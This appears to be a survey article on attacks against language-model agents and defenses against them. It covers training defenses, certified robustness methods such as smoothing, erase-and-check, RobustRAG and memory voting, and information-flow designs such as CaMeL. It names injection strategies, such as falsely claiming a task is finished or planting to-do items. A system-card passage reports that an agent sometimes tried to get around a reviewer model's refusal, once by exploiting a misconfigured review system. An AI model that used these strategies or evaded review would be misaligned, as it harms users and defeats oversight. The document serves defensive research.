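The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial training because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable, which Shi and colleagues suspect made readable attacks work better. A version of Gemini 2.5 without that training would have been a better control. Adding the warning to the prompt cut TAP's success on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%, but the warning also forbids the agent from sharing private information even when the user wants it to.

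### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

A developer might try to defend against more unseen attacks by collecting more attacks for training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PISmith and RL-Hammer, the two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Each attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with different user tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs, with 7,132 working injections, and RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39%, with 4,282.

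The team retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 AgentDojo pairs, using TAP, the genetic search and ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markup of a conversation. None of the three had supplied training attacks. The table gives the highest of the three success rates, in percent. It also includes results for a second model and for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy safe actions. The last column is for attacks from the team's own program, PIPETTE-Red.

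| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's larger collection gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four settings, but the test is small. The widest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 tasks against 11. If the two collections were equally good, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. In the other three settings, the gap is only one or two tasks. Help Net Security reports that the team chose these 40 pairs because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

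Supervised fine-tuning also made Llama worse at ordinary tasks. It completed 40% of them before this training and about 16% after training on either of the older collections. An agent that can't finish its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's as well, which may explain part of the low rates after fine-tuning.

To check whether the older attackers had mostly reworded a few strategies, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They converted the explanations into lists of numbers and looked for a small set of strategies that could be combined to reproduce them:

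minimize over D and Γ: ½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

Each column of X is one explanation, and each column of D is one strategy. Γ gives the amount of each strategy in each explanation. The first term measures how badly the combinations match the explanations, and the second favors combinations of few strategies. The strategies the method found include claiming the user's task is finished and then setting a new one, and presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list.

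For each new injection, the program finds the closest strategies in this dictionary, and a language model rates how fully they explain it. The explainability score (ES) is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. As the dictionary was built from more of RL-Hammer's injections, its ES on unseen ChatInject attacks leveled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. The ES of the dictionary built from PISmith's injections also stopped improving early.

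PIPETTE-Red therefore gives its attacker an extra reward for novelty:

r_cov = success · (1 − ES)

Success is 1 if the injection works and 0 otherwise, so strange text that fails gets no reward. The program regularly rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the old strategies in it, which prevents the attacker from being rewarded again for reusing one. Its dictionaries scored about 0.60 and 0.77, and training on its attacks gave the lowest injection success rate in every row of the table.

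This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. PIPETTE-Red's collection for Qwen was also the largest, with 8,299 injections, so variety and quantity increased together. Training on equally large samples from each collection would separate their effects. Nobody has compared the model's ratings of the explanations with human judgment, and He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

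The complete defense, PIPETTE, also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the data contains instructions and whether the planned tool call serves the user's request. On Qwen3.6-27B, the genetic search succeeded on 70% of the 40 pairs with no defense, 30% with SecOPD, the separate training method for reasoning models, and 5% with PIPETTE. On GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE reduced the success rate from 92.5% to 10%. The attacks adapted to each agent's behavior over about 250 attempts, but the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and was given no instructions specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about the check could focus on making the harmful action look like part of the user's request.

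### Shortcuts

Defenses can also fail on new attacks because the model learned a cue that happened to accompany the training attacks, such as appearing at the end of the text. Such a model will reject harmless text with the same cue and may follow injected instructions that lack it. Testers can look for both errors.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. SecAlign's refusal rate was 3.5% on the first question and 34% on the second.

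This counts as an error only if both questions are in the trusted part of the input, since StruQ and SecAlign are supposed to ignore questions in the data. Penman's test did put the extra question in the trusted instructions, and it found a much smaller loss with Meta-SecAlign, whose designers had varied the position of the injections in training.

Li and colleagues added a single word common in attacks, such as "override", to a harmless prompt. These trigger words raised false refusals by up to 50%, while random technical terms of similar length, added as a control, did not. Accuracy also fell by up to 40% on harmless questions about topics missing from the defense's training data.

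An imperative tone is another possible cue. AutoDojo, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues published in June 2026, shows what happens when an attack lacks it. Its search rewrites injections for a given agent and defense over only six rounds. On agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, it raised the success rate against three filters well above that of a fixed attack:

| Filter | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
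|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |

The attacks worked best when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. On such tasks, the attacks got past PIGuard in 54.2% of cases, compared with 17.3% when the user's request specified the action and all its details. An attacker can add a to-do item written like the others, which leaves little for a filter that looks for commands to detect.

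The search method also mattered. With the same number of trials on the agent, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded against DataFilter in only 5.7% of cases. A tester who had held out only those four methods would have greatly overestimated the filter's strength.

### Training on activations

A defense could also learn from the model's internal activations instead of its answers. In activation consistency training, which Shah and colleagues applied to prompt injection in May 2026, the model reads a text with an injection while a frozen copy reads the clean version. Training reduces the difference between their activations:

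L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h_θ(x_inj)[ℓ, t] − h_ref(x_clean)[ℓ, t] ‖²

Here h is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t. The sum covers only the tokens that both inputs share at the end, usually about six, which mark where the model's response begins. The model should therefore start its response in the same state as it would without the injection. Shah and colleagues compared this with training the model to reproduce the frozen copy's answer to the clean text.

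Activation training and answer training used the same 500 simple injections. The tests included other benchmarks, including one that places the injection at the start, middle or end of the text. On GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed attacks in one benchmark succeeded 29.6% of the time after activation training and 4.4% after answer training. But attackers trained against each defended model succeeded 37.0% of the time against activation training and 57.4% against answer training. The defense that did better on the fixed benchmark therefore did worse under adaptive attack.

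Activation training wasn't better on every model. On Phi-4-reasoning, answer training resisted the trained attacker better, though it lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, both methods cut the success rate of fixed attacks to nearly zero, but neither resisted the trained attacker well.

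## What can be proved about robustness to injection

A defense that survives testing may still fail against a better attack. A certificate proves that no attack in a stated perturbation set changes the output on a given input. Researchers can certify many images against small changes. For text, it is hard to find a set that is small enough for a proof and still contains the injections people write.

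### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can give almost any classifier a provable radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version for images in 2019. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most common label.

Suppose a share p of the noisy copies gets the label "cat". A small change to the image shifts the noise only slightly, so the altered image produces mostly the same noisy copies with similar probabilities. The share of "cat" votes therefore can't fall far, whatever the classifier does. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, write the resulting radius as:

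r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ is the share of votes the label needs. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On a color image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach this radius by changing all 3,072 values by about 3 brightness levels each. The RobustBench leaderboard allows changes of up to 8 levels, so the certificate doesn't cover every attack allowed there.

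More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the picture harder to classify, which lowers p. Nobody can compute p exactly, so testers estimate it from a sample of copies and use a cautious lower bound. The certificate then holds with, say, 99% confidence.

The proof uses no information about the classifier except p, so it applies to a language model of any size. For text, the noise has to change, hide or delete characters or tokens.

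### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM applies this idea to jailbreaks. Its main designer describes it in a chapter of his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024). The defense makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether each response breaks the developer's rules and returns one that matches the majority result. Changing a few characters often stops a string found by GCG, the gradient search, from working, but the model can usually still understand an ordinary request.

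SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. SmoothLLM then calculates how often random changes alter at least k characters. The assumption may not hold, because the attacker chooses the suffix.

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on two small models. The attack's success rate fell gradually as they changed more characters, but it did not drop to zero. They therefore allow the attack to succeed with probability at most ε after k or more changes.

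In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24. From measurements with GCG on Llama 2, they set k = 6 and ε = 5%, meaning that the attack succeeds with probability at most 5% once at least 6 characters of the suffix have changed. At least 6 of the 24 changes fall in the suffix with probability 97.8%, so the attack fails on a single copy with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 93%. If the copies behave independently, the attack fails against a majority vote of three copies with probability 98.6%, and of the ten copies they suggest with probability over 99.9%.

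The weak point is the 5%, which is estimated from an average over many suffixes. Suppose one suffix in twenty survives nearly all random changes and the others never do. The average is still 5%, but the attacker would use the suffix that survives, and voting doesn't help against it because it works on almost every copy. The proof also assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense, the same assumption that made many earlier test results misleading.

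### Erasing tokens

Kumar and colleagues proposed a simpler method, erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). To guard against added suffixes, the method deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It runs a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

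If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions that the method checks is the original prompt. The method must therefore reject the longer prompt if the filter recognizes the original as harmful. This proof holds regardless of how the attacker found the suffix. But it doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses, and each extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

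Checking suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in the text, the number of versions to check grows very quickly, with about 2.5 billion ways to delete 5 tokens from a text of 200.

### The worst detector that fits the data

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025; not the SecPO team) gives upper and lower bounds on the robustness of several jailbreak defenses. The upper bounds come from a strong white-box search for attacks. Under this search, models with each of four defenses that don't use randomness, including a perplexity filter, refused at most 2% of harmful requests. With SmoothLLM or either of two defenses that change tokens at random, they refused 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues think these figures are higher mostly because randomness hindered the search, much as obfuscated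 gradients had hindered attacks on image classifiers.

To get lower bounds, they applied smoothing to a detector that labels requests as harmful. If the detector flags a share p of the noisy copies of a harmful request, the certificate has to hold for every detector that flags the same share. This includes the worst one, which would flag copies that are common for the original request but rare for the altered one.

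Finding the worst detector is a version of the knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original text, and its value is its probability under the altered text. The knapsack must hold a total weight of p at the lowest possible value. Packing the items in order of value per unit of weight, lowest first, solves the problem exactly.

The result is especially simple when the noise hides each token with probability β. If the attacker has replaced d tokens, the two texts can produce the same noisy copy only when the noise hides all d of them, which happens with probability β^d. The share of flagged copies after the attack, p_adv, is then at least:

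p_adv ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1 and a perfect detector (p = 1), this guarantees a share of 0.1 after one replaced token, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. A detector that raised the alarm only when most copies looked harmful would have no certificate even for one replaced token.

Chen and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold τ at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the average certified radius over 50 harmful requests was 2.00 tokens when the noise hid tokens and 2.02 when it replaced them with random ones. So for a typical request in this set, the alarm still goes off after an attacker replaces any two tokens. Raising the threshold to 0.1 in six representative configurations reduced the average radius to zero.

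Such a low threshold requires many runs of the detector. To compute the certificates, Chen and colleagues ran it on a million noisy copies of each request. A company using the detector would also need tens of thousands of copies of every incoming message, since a smaller sample would often contain no flagged copy. False alarms are also a concern, because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold on a set of harmless prompts and have no independent estimate of how often it would block other harmless prompts.

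They also certified a detector built on Llama 3 8B against changes near the end of a request. They added padding at the end and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the tenth token. The average certified radius was 6.57 tokens when the noise hid tokens and 6.41 when it replaced them with random ones. These figures count replacements within the noisy region and do not limit the length of the suffix an attacker can add. If the noise hides every token in that region, the radius becomes infinite, because the detector no longer receives any token the attacker can change.

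### Text and images together

Delattre and colleagues extended smoothing to inputs that combine text and a picture. They selected 400 pairs from a collection of hateful memes in which the text and the picture each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. They added Gaussian noise to the picture and randomly replaced tokens in the suffix. The certificate guarantees that a safety classifier still labels the pair unsafe after an attacker adds up to d tokens to the text and changes the picture by up to ε. Separate certificates for text and picture don't imply this, because an attacker can change both at once.

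Delattre and colleagues certified an average image radius of 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token, compared with 3.99 when only the image could change. The average text budget was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for text alone. These averages cover only 100 pairs for which at least one method could prove something. With an image change of 0.5, they could certify 38% of the pairs for a budget of three tokens and almost none for five. The average text budget fell to 0.33 tokens when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text.

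The large image radii are largely due to the alarm threshold, which Delattre and colleagues took from Chen and colleagues. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, lowering τ from 0.5 to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ increases the radius from 0.64 to 2.60 without changing the classifier. A full certificate for one pair took about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU.

### An injection rewritten from scratch

Each detector certificate applies to an attack that the detector already catches, and guarantees that the detector will still catch it after a bounded edit. Suppose a detector flags an email that orders an agent to pay a new account, with a certified radius of two tokens. The attacker can't get that email past the detector by replacing two tokens, but he can write a false invoice instead. The email's certificate doesn't cover the invoice, which is a different input with its own value of p that may be close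 to zero. TAP and the genetic search rewrite injections in this way at every step.

A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens someone must remove from each harmful request to make it harmless. By that estimate, even an ideal judge could keep the label "harmful" for at most 2.12 replaced tokens on average. The GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is already near that limit, but a complete rewrite can change far more tokens and keep the harmful meaning.

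A defender could instead start from the harmless email and try to prove that no planted text changes what the agent does. The formula for hidden tokens shows how much noise this would require. Suppose the planted text replaces 30 ordinary tokens and the agent acts on a majority vote among noisy copies. Even if every copy of the original email led to the right action, β³⁰ would have to be at least 0.5, so the noise would have to hide about 97.7% of the tokens. The agent would see only about one token in 44, which is too few to summarize an inbox.

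### Outvoting a corrupted source

A different kind of certificate assumes that the attacker controls a limited number of sources but can write anything in them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed one in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Their defense, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so an instruction planted in one passage can't affect how the model reads the others.

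Suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question by reading nine passages separately and taking a majority vote. Six passages lead to answer A and three to answer B. An attacker who controls one of the six can switch its vote to B, but A still wins 5 to 4. With control of two, the attacker can make B win 5 to 4. The original 6 to 3 result is therefore certified against one corrupted passage but not two. In general, A is safe from k′ corrupted passages if its lead is greater than 2k′, since each one can move a vote from A to B and so cut the lead by two.

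Free-form answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are different strings. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, count how many answers contain each keyword, and drop the rare ones. It then prompts the model with the question again and only the remaining keywords. With the published settings, a keyword must appear in at least two of ten answers to be kept. If a malicious passage claims that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji and no other passage's answer mentions Fuji, the final prompt won't include the word.

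To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues find the keywords whose counts are close enough to the cutoff that an attacker could add them. They run the model with every combination of these keywords and check that the correct answer appears each time. If there are more than 15 such keywords, they skip this check and count the question as unprotected.

With ten passages, one of them malicious, the defense's certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and 26% to 38% on two sets of questions with short free-form answers. Certified accuracy fell as the attacker controlled more passages, reaching zero when five of the ten were malicious. In the best of the one-passage cases, the system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG, so the defense did not reduce accuracy. Each set had only 100 questions, and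 the models are old.

Published attacks reduced accuracy less than the certificates allow. In that best case, accuracy stayed at 72% under a prompt injection, compared with the certified 38%. The certificate therefore doesn't cover about half of the correct answers, which may be safe in practice or may fail under a stronger attack.

The certificate counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so the response could also contain false statements. The certificate also covers only a limited number of malicious passages, even if they all come from one attacker. Someone who gets five web pages into the top ten search results has five votes, so the guarantee depends on the search engine keeping such pages out.

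### Planted memories

Some agents store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory can affect other users' answers long afterward. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, proposes a defense in which the software signs each legitimate entry with a secret key and ignores unsigned ones. This stops someone who breaks into the database, but not a user who gets the agent itself to write and sign a false note.

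The second part is meant for that case. The software retrieves 20 signed entries, draws 5 at random and has the agent answer from them. It repeats this five times, and another model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The most common label determines which answer the user sees.

If one of the 20 entries is false, a random draw of 5 has a 25% chance of containing it. The chance that at least three of the five draws contain it is 10.4%, which Sharma gives as the certified limit on the attack success rate. The limit rises to 40.2% with two false entries and 68.4% with three. In 450 trials with one false entry, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

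The proof assumes that the attacker needs three of the five votes, but the published procedure only picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers could tie with two correct ones if the fifth gives the third label. If the attacker won every such tie, the worst-case limit would be 36.7%, because two contaminated draws would be enough. A rule that rejects ties would restore the 10.4% limit.

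The labels are a more basic difficulty. Sharma's questions are about the policies of an invented company, and a judge can hardly tell a false spending limit from the real one unless it already has the right answer. A company with a reliable list of right answers could give it to the agent.

Sharma also claims to prove that no filter which looks only at an entry's content can offer a useful guarantee. As stated, the theorem is false, since a filter that rejects everything lets no attack through. The weaker claim that a filter can't recognize every plausible lie from its wording alone seems right. A defense with a proof can still perform worse than one without. A-MemGuard has no certificate, but attacks succeeded against it 3.8% of the time, less than half the rate for SMSR.

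### Why votes suit facts better than actions

Voting works when many independent sources contain the same short answer, such as ten web pages that name the highest mountain. But when an agent pays a bill, the account number usually appears in only one file, so there are no correct copies to outvote a false number. The same is true of a contract deadline that appears in only one email.

Tasks that combine sources are also difficult. To book a trip, an agent may need a date from an email, a price from a website and a free evening from a calendar. If it reads each source separately, no single reading contains enough information to choose the right booking. Xiang and colleagues limited RobustRAG to questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones of this kind, but each of those would still need several uncorrupted sources.

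Errors also add up over a long task. If an agent took five steps and each had an independent 71% chance of being certifiable, the whole task would be certifiable only 18% of the time. The steps are not independent, though, because the result of one determines what the agent reads next. An attacker who changes an early step can lead the agent to pages he controls, and then the limit on corrupted sources no longer holds.

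Reading sources separately can help even without a vote. If the inbox assistant summarized each email in its own run, the attacker's email could distort its own summary but couldn't remove the summary of the email about the deadline. This protection would fail if the step that combines the summaries followed instructions in them.

### What papers mean by "provable"

What a robustness proof guarantees depends on what the attacker may change and which output the proof protects. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. Those figures are test results, while the proof covers jailbreaks that differ from a given prompt in a limited number of tokens. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies models against small changes such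 as synonyms, but an attacker can plant a new instruction without making such changes.

Other guarantees concern a different attacker. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers certificates for agents that call tools, but against an attacker who tampers with the training data. Delattre and colleagues describe their text attack as prompt injection, but it adds a suffix to a prompt to get unsafe content past a filter, which is closer to a jailbreak than to a planted email.

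MELON was designed to defend against planted instructions, and its paper's title describes the defense as provable. Nasr and colleagues still broke it by making the injection behave differently in the two runs that MELON compares. A correct proof may offer no protection if the attacker can violate one of its assumptions.

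## Reasons injection may be easier to defend against than image attacks

Certificates cover few of the injections that people write, but defenders of agents have advantages that defenders of image classifiers did not. The software around the agent can track where each piece of text came from and block actions. Most attackers can't read the model's weights, and the model can reason before it acts. Researchers disagree about how much these advantages help, but the attack success rates that developers report fell sharply in 2026.

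### Labels on text

The classifier receives only the sum of the original panda picture and the attacker's change, and nothing in that sum marks which pixels the attacker changed. An agent's software, however, fetches the email itself, so it can identify which part of the input came from outside.

Chen and colleagues, who developed the SecPO training method, argue that in most real cases it is clear which inputs to trust. They count a user's command, a trusted website and an email from an acquaintance as trusted, and a random email, an untraceable file or a copied paragraph as untrusted. If inputs are labelled correctly, the model only has to stop obeying text labelled untrusted, without having to work out which text is hostile.

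Labels can fail in some of these examples. Someone may have broken into the acquaintance's account, and a trusted shopping site publishes reviews by strangers. A label can also be too strict. A programmer who tells an agent to install a project by following its README wants the agent to obey instructions in a file that outsiders may have edited. Chen and colleagues leave such requests out of their experiments, but companies that sell agents have to handle them.

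Even a correct label may not control what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this objection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which ensure that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the label.

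Training can make a model pay more attention to the label, but David C considers this an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. Probes by Ye and colleagues support him on current models, where a text's style affected the role the model assigned to it far more than its tags did. But his argument doesn't show how far training could lower the error rate.

### The right answer without the injection

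Adversarial training needs a correct answer for every attacked input. With images, the original label is reliably correct only if the changes are small. But trainers who insert an injection into clean text can use the model's answer to the clean text as the correct one, as SecPO does, no matter how long or strange the injection is. The undefended model can already give that answer, so training doesn't have to teach it a new skill.

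The clean answer is unreliable when the added text changes facts the task depends on. Suppose a supplier emails a bill for $500, then writes again to correct the amount to $400. The user asks an agent to pay what is owed. Without the second email the answer is $500, so a model trained to give that answer would overpay. If a fraudster had written the second email, $500 would be correct. The supplier's email and the fraudster's could have the same wording, so the model can't tell from the text which amount to pay.

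Trainers avoid this problem by planting commands and leaving the facts unchanged. The model then learns little about false facts, and LocalAlign, which trains on planted commands, hardly reduced the success of attacks that used false facts. The clean version is also available only in training. When a real email arrives, nobody knows which sentences to remove, so nobody can compute the answer the model would give without the injection.

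### Attackers who cannot read the weights

The strongest attacks on image classifiers used the network's gradients, which the attacker computed on their own computer. An attacker can't compute gradients for a commercial agent whose weights are secret, and a perplexity filter can catch much of the gibberish produced by gradient searches on other models.

Attackers who can only send queries have to pay for them and may get caught, whereas someone attacking a private copy of an image classifier could fail a thousand times without anyone noticing. David C expects that most attackers limited to queries will have to refine an attack before it works. Early versions may cause failed tool calls, so he advises operators to log and respond to these failures.

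But people can write injections without gradients. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, contestants broke all 13 models for less than $5 in prize money per successful attack, although that figure leaves out the time of those who won nothing.

Attacks also transfer between models, though less reliably from weak models to strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on an open Qwen model but on none of the closed models. An attacker targeting a well-defended product may therefore have to develop attacks on that product, where the company can watch for suspicious accounts.

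Secrecy did not protect image classifiers either, because images made to fool one network often fooled another. Without gradients, attacks on agents are probably slower and more expensive, but still possible.

### Stopping the action

An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the classifier outputs the wrong label. But an agent that accepts a planted instruction usually does no harm until it calls a tool, and that call passes through ordinary software whose rules the planted text can't change. David C therefore wants developers to restrict what the system can do with fixed rules outside the model, instead of only trying to keep hostile text out.

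He compares the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. An assistant that reads strangers' emails would then lose access to any tool a stranger shouldn't use.

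CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is less drastic. It separates control, meaning which steps the agent takes, from the data used in those steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a certain file:

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
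2. The software starts the program and opens the file.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns the amount and the account number.
4. The software records that both values came from the file, and checks the payment against its security rules before making it.

If the file also contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, it can't add that step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the file. Even if the second model is completely fooled, it can only return a wrong amount or account number. A security rule could require the user to approve any account number that came from a file.

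Microsoft's FIDES also uses information flow control, which tracks where information came from and limits where it can go. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft designed FIDES to prevent indirect injection deterministically, regardless of how the model responds to a text.

This protection makes some tasks difficult or impossible. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the list. AutoDojo's attacks worked best on open-ended tasks of this kind, so a fixed plan protects the agent partly by excluding the tasks that are easiest to attack. Rules that require the user's approval also slow tasks down, and users who have to approve every payment may stop reading the details.

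Limiting the damage doesn't make the model robust. The assistant that left a contract deadline out of its summary could have done so without calling a tool. A rule that allows payments to the electricity company won't stop an agent from paying it the wrong amount. Such rules protect only against harms that a developer foresaw and could describe to a program.

An agent may also try to get around a block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model had just refused to let a coding agent run a command. At maximum reasoning effort, an agent using the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in the badly configured review system. Astra never tried to get past the refusal. The test involved no injection, but an attacker could try to exploit the same gaps.

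A rule given to the model as written instructions is weaker than a rule enforced by software. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Software that held every payment until the user approved it would have stopped the remaining unauthorized transactions, except any the user approved by mistake.

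### Time to reason

Making models larger had done little for their robustness. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested whether more reasoning before each answer would help more. The experiments used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, with no adversarial training for the tasks studied.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore all text between two markers. The attacker could write anything between the markers and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. One attack filled the space with many examples of wrong answers. Longer attacks worked better, but for any given length, the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned more.

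When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer times seven, a little more reasoning made the attack more successful. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some computation to work out the attacker's answer. With still more reasoning, the model returned to the user's problem.

Zaremba and colleagues also planted instructions in web pages. The model had to answer a factual question from a page that contained the answer and several orders to output "COMPROMISED" instead. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. These were simple attacks, though. The attacker's goal had nothing to do with the user's question, and they did not use their adaptive attack program on this task.

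Other attacks were harder to stop. With white-box access, the researchers used gradients to optimize artificial embeddings. More reasoning helped the model resist them in nearly all the math tasks, but attacks with enough of these embeddings still worked well. In a separate jailbreak test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. Raising reasoning from the lowest level to the highest only about doubled the average number of attempts they needed per success, from 11.0 to 22.6.

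Reasoning hardly helped when the rules were unclear. An attacking model could usually rephrase a harmful request until a helpful answer no longer clearly broke a rule. Reasoning could also fail to stop an injection that resembles a normal business request, since more reasoning can't reveal a company policy the agent has never seen.

Reasoning also seemed to help with images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16 brightness levels to fool Google's chatbot Bard. The same pictures had fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time. o1 classified them more accurately when it reasoned longer. Longer reasoning also improved its accuracy on the unaltered pictures, so part of the gain came from generally better recognition. Nobody had optimized the altered pictures against o1, so the result doesn't show that reasoning would withstand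 PGD, the standard gradient attack on image classifiers.

An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to attack. They note that an operator could watch for unusually short reasoning.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason longer, assuming the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Companies that hide their models' reasoning may therefore gain more from longer reasoning than developers who show every step.

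*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. The paper's explanation is that reasoning lets a model apply its security instructions to an attack, but only if the parts of the attack resemble its training data. If this is right, reasoning adds to the benefits of adversarial training but can't replace it.

Reasoning doesn't make an agent safer in every product. VentureBeat reported that in browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with Anthropic's safeguards and reasoning both on. The difference was small, but with reasoning off, no attacks succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

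### What developers measured

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish injection results when they release a model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives early figures from a test by Gray Swan, which runs the public attack contests. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for later models from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 *System Card* (2026). The remaining figures come from OpenAI's report on Astra.

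| Model | Attack | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On an agent that operates a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Later Gray Swan test, Anthropic's report | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
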